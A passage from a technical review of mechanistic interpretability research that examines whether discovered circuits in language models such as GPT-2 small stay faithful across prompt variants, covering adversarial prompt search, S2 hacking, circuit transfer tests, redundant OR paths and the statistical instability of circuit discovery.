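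*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the replaced activations change the conditions under which the circuit's own components operate. The paper compared pairs of greater-than circuits of equal size and checked how often the circuit that did worse on held-out behaviour got the better faithfulness score. This happened in 4.4% of pairs when the replacement activations were resampled from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. Resampling is therefore much safer here, although ranking two circuits correctly is easier than measuring how far either is from the model. To test for distortion, the paper restores selected signals from the intact model and checks whether this reverses the wrong rankings. A similar test on the crossed IOI pairs could restore the clean object and place outside the circuit, keep the unrelated names, and measure how much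 of each divergence remains.

### Choosing prompts more cleverly

Most randomly sampled prompts are unremarkable. An improvement that takes little compute is to run the full model first and select prompts on which the circuit seems likely to fail. Zhang and colleagues did this for IOI, running the circuits on all the prompts that GPT-2 small got wrong but only about a tenth of those it got right. The published circuit reproduces few of the model's errors, so disagreements are far more common on the prompts it got wrong.

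This selection finds a different kind of failure than the list of highest KL divergences does. In all twenty IOI pairs on that list, the model confidently gives the right name. When the model is wrong and the circuit is right, the KL divergence can be very small. For example, if the model gives the two names probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, and the circuit gives them 0.55 and 0.45, their answers differ but the divergence is only 0.02. A search for the largest divergence would miss this prompt, so finding changed answers requires searching for them directly.

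Neither method uses each result to choose the next prompt, as a directed search would. Researchers already have tools for such a search, which they built to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) introduced one, evolutionary prompt optimisation, which works for any target that is differentiable with respect to the input tokens. The divergence between a model and its circuit meets this condition if the patch activations are held fixed, because the circuit run is then an ordinary forward pass with some of its inputs replaced by constants.

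Applied to a circuit, the search would look for the clean prompt x with the highest value of

KL( M(x) ‖ C(x, x′) ) + (λ/n) · Σ_i ln p_i

where n is the number of tokens and p_i is the probability that the model gives to token i after the preceding ones. The second term penalises improbable text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the search tends to produce gibberish. The steps would be:

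1. Start with an ordinary task prompt and compute the score.
2. Use the gradient to estimate, for every position in the prompt and every token in the vocabulary, how much the score would rise if that token were put there.
3. Run the model and the circuit on a batch of the most promising replacements. The gradient is only a local approximation, and switching from one word to another is a large step.
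4. Keep the best prompt and repeat.

Evolutionary prompt optimisation keeps several prompts, each with a different trade-off λ between fluency and score, so its results range from fluent text with a moderate score to strange text with a high one. *ContextBench* (2025) added a variant that freezes the tokens that contribute most to the score and has a second language model rewrite the words around them. *ADAPT* (2026) also uses prompt optimisation to study individual features.

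A fluent prompt may still fall outside the task. For example, the search could replace the second "John" with "Peter", which leaves a natural sentence but gives the IOI task no correct answer. Restricting replacements to the template's slots avoids this and may make the gradient unnecessary. With 100 names, 8 objects and 10 places, the template allows more than 600 billion pairs of prompts, but a search that changes one slot at a time has only 4 × 100 + 2 × 8 + 2 × 10 = 436 candidates in each round. The search might get stuck on a pair where no single change increases the disagreement between the circuit and the model, so it would need many starting points, and failing to find a disagreement would not prove that none exists.

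Searching over the patch input as well would worsen the problem of leaking content. The optimiser would select inputs like the function with three variants of "file", because they produce high divergences whether or not the circuit lacks anything important. Fixing the replacement values, or keeping the original pairing, would make the results easier to interpret.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have run this kind of search over the prompts of a language-model circuit. The nearest work searches over something else or tests a different kind of explanation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weight matrices of a small language model into thousands of simple pieces and estimated which pieces mattered for each token. If the estimates are right, removing the other pieces in any combination should change little. Removing random amounts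 of them raised the model's prediction loss only from 2.71 to 2.84. The researchers then used gradient ascent to search for the most damaging combination. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.22 after 320. This search varied the ablations, not the prompts, but it shows that a random sample or a short search can greatly understate the worst case, so a worst-case result needs to be reported with the number of search steps. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete resistance to such a search is necessarily desirable.

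Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for inputs that cause mismatches, but they tested sparse autoencoders and transcoders rather than circuits. These are simpler networks trained to reproduce a layer's activations or output through a small number of readable features. They looked for the largest mismatch across versions of a sentence with words replaced by synonyms, and across the continuous region between the corresponding vectors. An attack that maximises the mismatch gives a lower bound on its true maximum, and a formal verifier gives an upper bound. For GPT-2, both bounds rose in later layers, so the increase was not just due to the verifier overestimating the mismatch. However, some points in the continuous region do not correspond to any actual sentence, so a mismatch there may never occur on real text.

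A verifier can also search directly for inputs on which a circuit and its model disagree. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026, *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*) joined a network to a copy of its circuit so that both receive the same input. The verifier can then either prove that their outputs stay close throughout a region of inputs or produce an input on which they don't. They did this only for vision models.

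A language model can also write the test prompts. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) used this method to test claims that certain features represent reasoning. Given text that activated a feature, the language model wrote non-reasoning passages meant to activate it and paraphrases of the reasoning meant not to. The researchers ran each passage through the model under study and measured the feature's activation. For IOI, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used only eight objects and note that the circuit might behave very badly on others. A language model could help by proposing new objects and settings.

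A single disagreement is a poor guide to repairing a circuit. Wu and colleagues point out that a circuit can agree with the model on one prompt by coincidence while computing a very different function. Adding the right edges may then worsen the match on that prompt even as it brings the circuit closer to the model overall. A researcher who repairs a circuit because of one disagreement therefore has to test the repair on many new prompts.

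## Does a circuit still hold when the prompts change?

Researchers can test how far a circuit holds beyond the prompts used to find it by running it unchanged on a new kind of prompt. They can also find a separate circuit for each kind of prompt and run each circuit on the other kinds. In both tests, many circuits stop matching the model after changes that look minor, such as an added clause or a question about a different item in a list.

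### The IOI circuit when both names repeat

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) ran the published indirect object identification (IOI) circuit on prompts where its algorithm should fail. The algorithm removes every repeated name and outputs the one that remains, so it works only if the right answer occurs once. The DoubleIO prompts repeat the right answer, which is the indirect object (IO). For example, John and Mary go to the store, and "Mary was happy" comes before "John gave a drink to". Both names occur twice, so the algorithm removes both and can't output the right answer, "Mary". The TripleIO prompts also add "Mary sat on a bench", so "Mary" occurs three times. Even if the algorithm removed only the most frequent name, it would remove "Mary" and give the wrong answer, "John".

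GPT-2 small still gives "Mary" the higher logit on both variants, though by a smaller margin than on the original prompts. Nainani and colleagues compared the model with the circuit on 200 prompts of each kind by taking the ratio of their average logit differences.

| Prompts | Circuit's logit difference | Model's logit difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.119 | 3.484 | 0.895 |
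| DoubleIO | 2.722 | 2.118 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 3.174 | 1.227 | 2.586 |

On TripleIO prompts, the circuit does better than the model instead of failing in the way the algorithm predicts. The model's average logit difference corresponds to odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of "Mary", and the circuit's corresponds to about 24 to 1, so the circuit is a poor match for the model even though it gets nearly every answer right.

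Nainani and colleagues traced the excess to the ablation and named the effect S2 hacking, after the second occurrence of the subject, John. It works as follows:

1. In the full model, the duplicate token heads respond to both repetitions. They register that "Mary" has occurred before as well as that "John" has.
2. The published circuit specifies the token at which each head does its work. Its only path into the duplicate token heads starts at the second "John". The original prompts have no second "Mary", so the search could not have found a path from it.
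3. The test replaces everything outside the circuit with average values. This deletes the signal that "Mary" is a repeat and keeps the signal that "John" is.
4. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive evidence against "John" only, and they steer the name mover heads away from it.
5. The name mover heads copy "Mary".

Attention patterns in individual heads support this account. S-inhibition head 8.6 (layer 8, head 6) attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John". Duplicate token head 3.0 and induction heads 5.5 and 5.9 show a similar shift. Two other S-inhibition heads, 7.3 and 7.9, attend mainly to the second "John" even in the full model, which may be why the model usually gets the answer right.

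Nainani and colleagues then looked for the circuits that GPT-2 small uses on the new prompts, with the same method that Wang and colleagues had used to find the original. Both new circuits contain all 26 heads and 110 edges of the original, and neither has any new heads. The DoubleIO circuit has 10 extra edges, which carry information from the second "Mary". The TripleIO circuit has those 10 and another 10 for the third "Mary". The original circuit therefore contains 92% of the DoubleIO circuit's edges and 85% of the TripleIO circuit's, and Nainani and colleagues conclude that it generalises surprisingly well.

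That conclusion is reasonable as a claim about which heads the model uses. But the original circuit still doesn't explain the model's output on these prompts, because it lacks the few edges that carry the information that makes the model less confident. Adding those edges helps a lot on TripleIO, where the gap between circuit and model shrinks from 1.95 logits to 0.25. It helps only a little on DoubleIO, where the original circuit is 0.60 logits above the model and the extended one is 0.50 below it. The evidence for the DoubleIO circuit therefore comes more from measurements of individual heads than from its score. Nainani and colleagues also did not fully explain how the model chooses between two repeated names, though they found that it does better when the right name comes first and that one early head, 2.2, attends mostly to whichever name came first.

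Shared components can also be weak evidence of a shared explanation. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 prompts per task, for six tasks in five models. When they built circuits from attention heads and MLP layers with EAP-IG, a median of 88.6% of the components in a prompt's circuit recurred in at least half of the task's prompts. Yet ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, because many components recur in every task. When they used single neurons instead, the circuits were specific to their tasks, but the median reuse was only 3.9%. The coarser circuits consist largely of MLP layers. The IOI circuit consists of heads whose roles researchers have tested, so the reuse of its heads is more informative than the overlap figure alone would suggest.

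### Swapping circuits between variants of a task

Rai and colleagues ran a much broader test. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks: 7 for IOI, 17 for entity binding, 5 for addition and 3 for sequence completion, in which the model continues a repeated list of names. An entity-binding prompt lists objects and the boxes they are in, such as a medicine in box D and a rose in box C, then ends with an unfinished sentence about one box, "Box D contains the". They tested GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each only on tasks it could do reasonably well.

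For each variant, they used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges. They then ran it on 200 test prompts from another variant that differed in one respect, such as the number of people or the order of the names. The shortfall of circuit i on variant j is

f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

where f is normalised faithfulness, D_j is the test set of variant j, and C_j is the circuit found on that variant. A transfer fails if the shortfall exceeds a noise level. To set that level, Rai and colleagues scored the same circuit on two random resamples of its test prompts, 2,000 times over, and took the difference that 95% of the repetitions stayed below. The median was 0.056.

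| Task | Example of a change | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Two people or three | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | The question concerns the first item or the eighth | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | "10 + 50 =" or "10 + 30 + 20 =" | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | A shorter or longer pattern to match | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total (136 pairs) | | 43 | 86 | 7 |

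One of the largest failures occurs on questions about the last item in an eight-item list. On prompts that ask Qwen about the eighth item, the circuit found on those prompts scores 0.93, while the circuit found on first-item questions scores 0.27. (The paper's main text describes this as a fall from 0.93 to 0.27 for the first-item circuit, but its full results give that circuit 0.80 on its own prompts.) The first-item circuit scores between 0.68 and 0.89 on questions about items one to seven, so the sharp drop comes only at the eighth. All three entity-binding pairs that transfer in neither direction involve the eighth item. Perhaps these models use a partly different mechanism to find the last item, which is nearest the question.

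The other four pairs that transfer in neither direction are IOI pairs. Three of them, one in each of the three models, replace names with labels such as "Person X" and "Person Y". In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on names scores 0.56 on labels, compared with 0.83 for the circuit found on labels. On names, the circuit found on labels scores 0.60, compared with 0.73 for the circuit found on names.

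The 86 one-way pairs include failures of very different sizes. For addition, no shortfall is larger than about 0.03, and shortfalls that small exceed the threshold only because addition scores vary so little. The first-item circuit's shortfall on the eighth item is 0.66. The noise level covers only the choice of test prompts, not the chance that a second run of circuit discovery would return somewhat different edges, so some of the narrow failures might not recur.

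A more serious problem is that the rule counts only shortfalls. In Qwen, the circuit found on lists of eight items scores 1.98 on lists of two, where the native circuit scores 1.11. The rule treats this as a successful transfer, although the circuit favours the right answer far more than the model does. The rule would also miss S2 hacking, since the original circuit scores 1.285 on DoubleIO, higher than the extended circuit's 0.765. If Rai and colleagues had counted large excesses as failures, the number of pairs that transfer both ways could only have been lower than 43.

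One of their IOI variants is effectively a DoubleIO prompt because it adds a clause in which Mary is talking on the phone. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on ordinary two-person prompts scores 0.61 on this variant, close to the 0.56 of the variant's own circuit, and shows no sign of S2 hacking. The test probably explains the difference. Each edge in their circuits covers every token position, so the test can't cut a path from the second "Mary" while keeping the same path from the second "John". Their patch inputs also change only the second "John", so the activations that replace everything outside the circuit come from prompts that still repeat "Mary". The same change of prompt can therefore inflate a circuit's score or leave it ordinary, depending on how researchers specify the circuit and the ablation.

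### One circuit for two unrelated tasks

An obvious remedy for poor transfer is to include several kinds of prompts when searching for the circuit. Rai and colleagues tested what this produces by mixing two unrelated tasks in equal parts. In Llama, the results for addition and entity binding were:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
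| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Each single-task circuit is nearly useless on the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both, largely because it contains parts of both single-task circuits. Of its edges, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 15% only in the addition circuit, and 2% in neither. A circuit limited to 5% of the model's edges can apparently contain two mechanisms. In GPT-2 small, that limit is about 1,600 edges, and a circuit found on a mixture of IOI and sequence completion scored 0.63 on both tasks.

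The result held for all ten combinations of tasks and models that Rai and colleagues tested with EAP-IG, in that every mixed circuit scored at least 0.46 on both of its tasks. A cruder gradient method gave some exceptions, including a mixed circuit that scored 0.71 on addition but only 0.08 on entity binding. The mixture doesn't have to be balanced. In GPT-2 small, the mixed circuit reached 88% of the dedicated IOI circuit's score once IOI prompts made up 30% of the data.

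A high score on a varied set of prompts is therefore compatible with a circuit that merges several mechanisms. Such a circuit may predict the model's output well, but a researcher who interprets it as one algorithm will be misled. Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before looking for circuits, an approach they call data-driven circuit discovery. Their version has four steps:

1. Estimate the importance of every edge separately for each prompt.
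2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total importance.
3. Group prompts whose sets are similar, using a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Run an existing circuit-discovery method on each group.

Without using task labels, the method sorted mixtures of different tasks into groups that each contained prompts from only one task. Within a task, for the seven pairs that had transferred in neither direction, it put all of the IOI prompts and 87–99% of the entity-binding prompts into groups dominated by one variant. The resulting circuits also divided by the variant they explained, clearly in four of the seven cases and less clearly in a fifth. Random groups showed a division in two cases.

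For the other 129 pairs, grouping was not consistently better than a random split. Rai and colleagues also had to supply the number of groups for these within-task tests, because the automatic rule typically produced about ten groups when there were only two or three variants. Assigning a new prompt to a group is also an open problem. So far, the method best finds the divisions that are also easiest to detect by swapping circuits.

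### Families of IOI prompts

Grouping prompts requires some record of how the model processed each one. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) obtains a more detailed record with ACC++, a method that needs no patch inputs. For each attention head that affects the answer, ACC++ splits the outputs of earlier components into simple pieces, each lying along one of the directions the head uses to decide where to attend. It then removes the most influential pieces until the head stops attending to a given token. The removed pieces are the signals that caused the attention, and ACC++ repeats the procedure on the heads that produced them.

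Franco and colleagues applied this to 3,000 IOI prompts, with 15 wordings and both orders of the two names, and grouped the circuits by how much they overlapped. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two families depending on whether the correct name came first or second, and wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits grouped by wording instead. In the larger Gemma-2 2B, neither name order nor wording divided the circuits cleanly.

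The two families in GPT-2 small share many heads, but those heads receive different signals in each. Name mover head 9.9 is an example. In "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and S-inhibition head 8.6 writes a matching signal at the final "to", which makes head 9.9 attend to "Kelly". When the right name comes first, this signal would point to the wrong person, and head 9.9 relies on more general signals about parallel structure. A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive rather than conclusive, but the finding that the signals differ does not depend on them.

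Rai and colleagues tested whether a circuit from one family is faithful on the other, which these comparisons don't show. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on prompts with the right name first scores 0.52 when the right name comes second, compared with 0.85 for the circuit found on those prompts. In the opposite direction, the scores are 0.55 and 0.59, a difference within the noise. Neither circuit should transfer if the families were entirely separate, but they share heads. A circuit of 1,600 edges may also include paths that only one family needs, whereas the IOI circuits that ACC++ traces in this model have about 150 edges.

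Smaller circuits can have almost no overlap across prompts. Wu and colleagues found circuits for individual prompts in a test of subject–verb agreement, where a phrase such as "The book on the table" requires a singular verb. In GPT-2 small, the prompt templates formed two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. They also tried models trained to have sparse connections, hoping that a more compact network would use one circuit for every template, but found no strong evidence that sparsity solves the problem.

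By contrast, the larger circuits of Rai and colleagues always overlap. The median overlap, measured as the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either, is 0.45 for pairs that transfer in neither direction, 0.55 for pairs that transfer in one direction and 0.54 for pairs that transfer in both. Two circuits found on separate halves of the same variant reach only 0.58. Overlap therefore predicts transfer poorly at this size, and only the pairs that fail in both directions have noticeably lower overlap.

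### An earlier warning from simplified models

The problem also arises with simplifications other than circuits. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) found it when they simplified the attention in small transformers trained to close brackets. The training strings used 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. To choose the right closing bracket, the model's second layer attends to the most recent bracket that is still open. Friedman and colleagues compressed the vectors that determine this attention to as few as four dimensions, chosen to preserve as much of the vectors' variation across training strings as possible.

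On new strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing, the compressed model made the same prediction as the original nearly 100% of the time. On unfamiliar patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the compressed model often gave different answers. Someone who studied only the compressed version would underestimate how well the original model generalises.

In a second simplification, Friedman and colleagues made the second layer attend only to its highest-scoring token instead of spreading its attention. The simplified model matched the original on unfamiliar patterns but not on strings nested more deeply than those in training, so passing one out-of-distribution test did not guarantee passing another. On the deeper strings, the original was right about 75% of the time and the simplified model did slightly better, the opposite of the first simplification's error. As in S2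 hacking, removing part of the model removed a source of its errors.

Similar gaps appeared in larger models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were wider for predictions that required an exact operation, such as copying a variable name from earlier in the function, than for predictions of spaces or common keywords. Simplifying one head that copies names reduced agreement with the original to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages.

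Friedman and colleagues suggest that a simplification keeps the features that vary most in the data, while harder inputs depend on features that vary less. In the bracket model, the compressed version captured whether a bracket was at an odd or even depth but lost finer distinctions. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows the same effect in a small network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. The network identified the easy feature perfectly with only two dimensions kept, but it was no better than chance on the hard one with fewer than four. Circuit discovery carries a similar risk when it averages the importance of edges over many prompts, because an edge that matters on only a few of them gets a low average.

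### What decides whether a circuit transfers

Whether a circuit holds on new prompts depends most clearly on whether the discovery prompts made the model use the paths that the new prompts require. The original IOI prompts, for example, could not reveal a path from a second "Mary". Rai and colleagues found that circuits discovered on three-person IOI prompts transferred to two-person prompts in all three models, but circuits discovered on two-person prompts did not transfer to three-person prompts. The harder three-person prompts presumably require most of the paths that the two-person prompts use, plus others.

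Researchers can't assume without testing that a circuit found on complicated prompts will also work on simpler ones. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on prompts with an added clause about Mary scores 0.55 on ordinary two-person prompts, while the circuit found on the ordinary prompts scores 0.73. More complicated prompts can shift the importance scores towards edges that matter less on simple prompts, so a circuit limited to a fixed number of edges can leave out some that are important for the simple ones.

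How different two prompts look to a reader is a poor guide to whether a circuit found on one will hold on the other. In Llama, three phrasings of the same addition question gave almost interchangeable circuits, while in GPT-2 small, reversing two names was enough to make a circuit fail. The changes that matter also differ between models, as GPT-2 small and Pythia show, so successful transfer in one model is weak evidence of transfer in another.

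Ranking candidate circuits by faithfulness can also give the wrong order, as it did for the greater-than circuits under zero ablation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* found the same problem among 1,680 circuits from four automated methods on fourteen tasks. For one method tested with zero ablation, choosing the more faithful circuit when the ranking was wrong lowered held-out performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. A researcher who needs a circuit for several kinds of prompts should therefore compare the candidates on each kind separately.

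A failed transfer alone does not show that the model has switched mechanisms. On the DoubleIO prompts, the original circuit lacked ten edges, all leading into heads it already contained.

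## When circuits differ between inputs, has the mechanism changed?

When a circuit fails on new prompts, or a search on those prompts returns a different circuit, the model may have switched to another mechanism. There are at least three other possible explanations. The search may have left out redundant or backup parts that the model did not need on the discovery prompts. Several subgraphs may fit the model equally well, so the search picks one more or less by chance. Or the ablation may have caused the failure. More than one of these explanations can be true at once, but each has its own test.

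| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Another mechanism | In the full model, disable the parts specific to each kind of prompt | Disabling one set of parts harms the model only on the matching kind of prompt |
| Missing redundant or backup parts | Ablate the suspected parts one at a time, then together | Each ablation alone does little, but the joint ablation does a lot |
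| Several equally good subgraphs | Repeat the search on fresh prompts of the same kind | The repeats differ about as much as circuits for different kinds of prompts, and all of them transfer |
| Effect of the ablation | Keep the circuit but change the replacement values, or the positions and edges they apply to | The failure shrinks, disappears or reverses |

The ablation is usually the easiest to check. S2 hacking, for instance, occurs only when the replacement values delete the signal that "Mary" is a repeat. A similar effect may have lowered the IOI circuit's best-known score, 87%. In a post about their paper, Miller and colleagues reported that they had to use mean activations from only about four prompts to reproduce that score. They suspect that such noisy means push the model towards particular wrong answers, whereas means over many prompts only remove information.

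### Redundant paths and the OR gate

Suppose a signal can reach component B along two paths and either path is enough, so B works as a logical OR gate. On every discovery prompt, both paths carry the signal. When ACDC ablates the first path, the output doesn't change because the signal still arrives along the second, so ACDC deletes the first path. Ablating the second path then changes the output a lot, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit matches the model perfectly on the discovery prompts but fails on prompts where only the first path is active.

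| Active paths | B in the full model | B in the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Both | On | On |
| Second only | On | On |
| First only | On | Off |
| Neither | Off | Off |

Whether this failure reveals another mechanism depends on what the two paths compute. If they do the same thing, the model works as before and the circuit is incomplete. If one path copies the answer from the prompt and the other recalls it from memory, the new prompts trigger a different mechanism.

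*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Zhu et al., 2025) proposed a way to recover both paths. Most searches start from the clean run and insert patch activations, which is called noising. Denoising starts from the patch run, where both paths are off, and restores clean activations. Restoring either path turns B on, so both paths register as important. But denoising misses AND gates, where B needs both signals and restoring only one doesn't turn it on. Chen and colleagues therefore run both searches. Edges found only by noising belong to AND gates, those found only by denoising belong to OR gates, and those found by both belong to "adders", in which each path makes its own contribution.

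They checked these labels on GPT-2 small's IOI task by removing one or two edges into the same component. Removing one OR edge changed the output little, while removing one AND edge did about as much damage as removing two. The labels are reliable only if the two searches return circuits of similar size. Otherwise, some additive edges are mislabeled as AND or OR edges. By their analysis, noising methods that estimate each edge's effect from gradients do worse than ACDC. These methods miss OR gates entirely because neither edge into the gate has an effect on its own.

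In their experiments, OR gates typically joined backup paths for the same function. If that holds more widely, a failure caused by a missing OR path will usually reflect a gap in the circuit rather than a new mechanism. Researchers often look for such gaps by ablating the whole circuit and checking whether the model can still do the task. This test detects a complete spare route, but it can miss an OR gate inside the circuit because ablating the circuit also disables B.

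### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether different circuits mean different mechanisms by varying the words in a prompt while keeping the task fixed. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and the model should continue with the target. In four of the conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, defined by how often the words occur in the Pythia models' training data. The fifth condition, the control, samples words from all four bands according to their natural frequency. They ran ACDC three times per condition, with fresh prompts each time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, which gave 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 circuits.

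In every model, two circuits for the same band overlap more than two circuits for different bands, which makes the circuits look specialised at first. To test whether the differences matter, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions, added edges from one band's circuit, and measured the gain in accuracy on that band and on the others.

| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Gain on own band (points) | Gain on other bands (points) |
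|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Between 81% and 97% of the gain carries over to the other bands, while adding the same number of random edges gains at most 3 points. The paper describes the added edges as unique to one band. But the gains equal the entire gap between the common edges and the complete circuit, and the paper reports that edges unique to one band add almost nothing once the widely shared edges are included. The test therefore probably added everything in a band's circuit outside the common edges. If so, it is good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but it provides little evidence about the unique edges alone.

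The edges common to all five conditions recover only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. But the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of it in every model above 70M. Repeated searches on the same band also find different edges. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21–27% of edges recur in all three searches, yet circuits from different searches do almost equally well on each other's prompts (the ratio of accuracies is between 0.990 and 1.017 across the five models). We would expect this result if several subgraphs fit equally well.

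The models do not seem to have a complete spare route for copying. Ablating a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of the 75 cases and to below 0.5% in the other six. The circuits differ mostly in the connections around a shared core, which contains most of the heads that do the copying.

Bayat Makou and colleagues found a similar pattern in a smaller study of subject–verb agreement, again with 75 circuits. Within the three bands they could match for word length, 94% to 99% of the gain carried over to other bands, and circuits for different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated searches on the same band.

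### Could the tests have missed a second mechanism?

Bayat Makou and colleagues also used interchange interventions, which swap an internal state between two inputs to test whether it plays the same causal role in both. They took the residual stream at the final position of a prompt from one band, inserted it into the run on a prompt from another band, and checked whether the model then gave the first prompt's answer. At the best layer, it did so at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. Success rates for swaps between bands and swaps within a band differed by at most 0.4 percentage points.

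However, the best layer comes late in the network, at layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M and 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B, when the answer may be largely settled. The swap shows that the bands represent the result in an interchangeable form, but it shows less about how the earlier layers obtained it. The models also process the bands differently in one respect. When the researchers converted the residual stream into a prediction after each layer, the prediction settled 61–72% of the way through the network for common words and 78–90% for rare ones, a delay they could not explain.

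A positive control, a task with two mechanisms known in advance, gives better evidence that the tests can detect a second mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on prompts that begin with one of two cues. After the first cue, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the query token and copy the token that follows it. After the second, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of those, disabling the attention heads after the first layer impaired only copying, and disabling the MLP layers after the first layer impaired only recall.

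The researchers then ran the same circuit search on these six models. Circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21, and the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other (−6% of the gain carried over). The method can therefore detect two separate mechanisms, at least in small models built to have them. Two mechanisms in a pretrained model may share more components and be harder to tell apart.

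The transfer test can also miss small effects. The smallest advantage on a circuit's own band that it has an 80% chance of detecting is 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The observed advantages were 1.6 to 2.9 points and statistically significant in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute them to resample ablation, since they nearly vanish under zero ablation. But zero ablation left the three largest models close to chance, where an advantage could hardly appear. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger than under resampling, at 5 to 7 points, but not statistically significant. The evidence rules out strong specialisation by frequency band in this task, but not slight specialisation.

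The study also doesn't test whether the bands use the same edges at different token positions, because each edge in these circuits covers every position. S2 hacking in the IOI circuit shows that such differences can matter.

### Keeping whole components hides the differences

Bayat Makou and colleagues would probably have missed much of this variation with the coarser source-level test, which keeps all the outgoing edges of every component in the circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges common to all five conditions give about 12% accuracy at edge level and 85 percentage points more at source level. The gap is smallest in Pythia-70M, at 22 points.

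The source-level score is so much higher because a component in a large model has many outgoing edges, and selecting one of them restores all the others. Two circuits that share their components but few of their edges therefore become almost identical. Both will work everywhere when compared at source level, whether or not the selected edges were enough. Passing a source-level test can support the claim that the circuit contains the right components, but not that the proposed connections between them explain the output.

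### Noise or several right answers?

Searches can find different circuits because the data are noisy, or because several circuits would fit equally well even with unlimited data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation without assuming either cause. For three tasks and three models, they resampled the prompts 100 times with replacement and reran EAP-IG each time. The resulting circuits had an average pairwise overlap of only 0.56. So an overlap of that size between circuits for two kinds of prompts is no evidence that the model treats those prompts differently.

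Part of the instability comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of each edge in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts was often close to half the mean. Gradient estimates from EAP, the simpler predecessor of EAP-IG, added noise that often pushed the standard deviation above the mean. A search averages each edge's scores across prompts and applies a cut-off, so a small change in the average can determine whether the edge enters the circuit.

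The search settings also affect which circuit is found. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one version of EAP-IG found a 28-edge circuit for the greater-than task. Another version, which combined the scores and ablated edges differently, found a 10-edge circuit. The two circuits shared three edges, an overlap of 0.086. They disagreed with the model on 19% and 20% of prompts respectively, so an average score gives almost no reason to prefer either. With error rates that high, they may be two incomplete pieces of one mechanism rather than two complete alternatives, and they may fail on different prompts.

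In a toy network, researchers can remove the noise by checking every possible circuit. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Méloux and other researchers did this for small networks trained on logical functions. They found several circuits with no errors, several valid interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the causal structure of the same network. The number of valid explanations grew steeply with network size. More data would not have singled out one explanation, because each already satisfied the criteria on every input.

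Candidate circuits that perform equally well on one set of inputs can differ on another. "Which Circuit is it?", a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, shows this with tiny networks trained on XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several subcircuits gave the right output on all four possible inputs. In a network trained almost without noise, one of the leading subcircuits matched the full network better when the researchers added noise to the inputs, and another matched it better when they scaled the inputs up, for example from 1 to 10. Training had fixed the network's output only at the four original points, so agreement there was weak evidence of agreement elsewhere. In a network trained with more noise, the leading subcircuits were much harder to tell apart.

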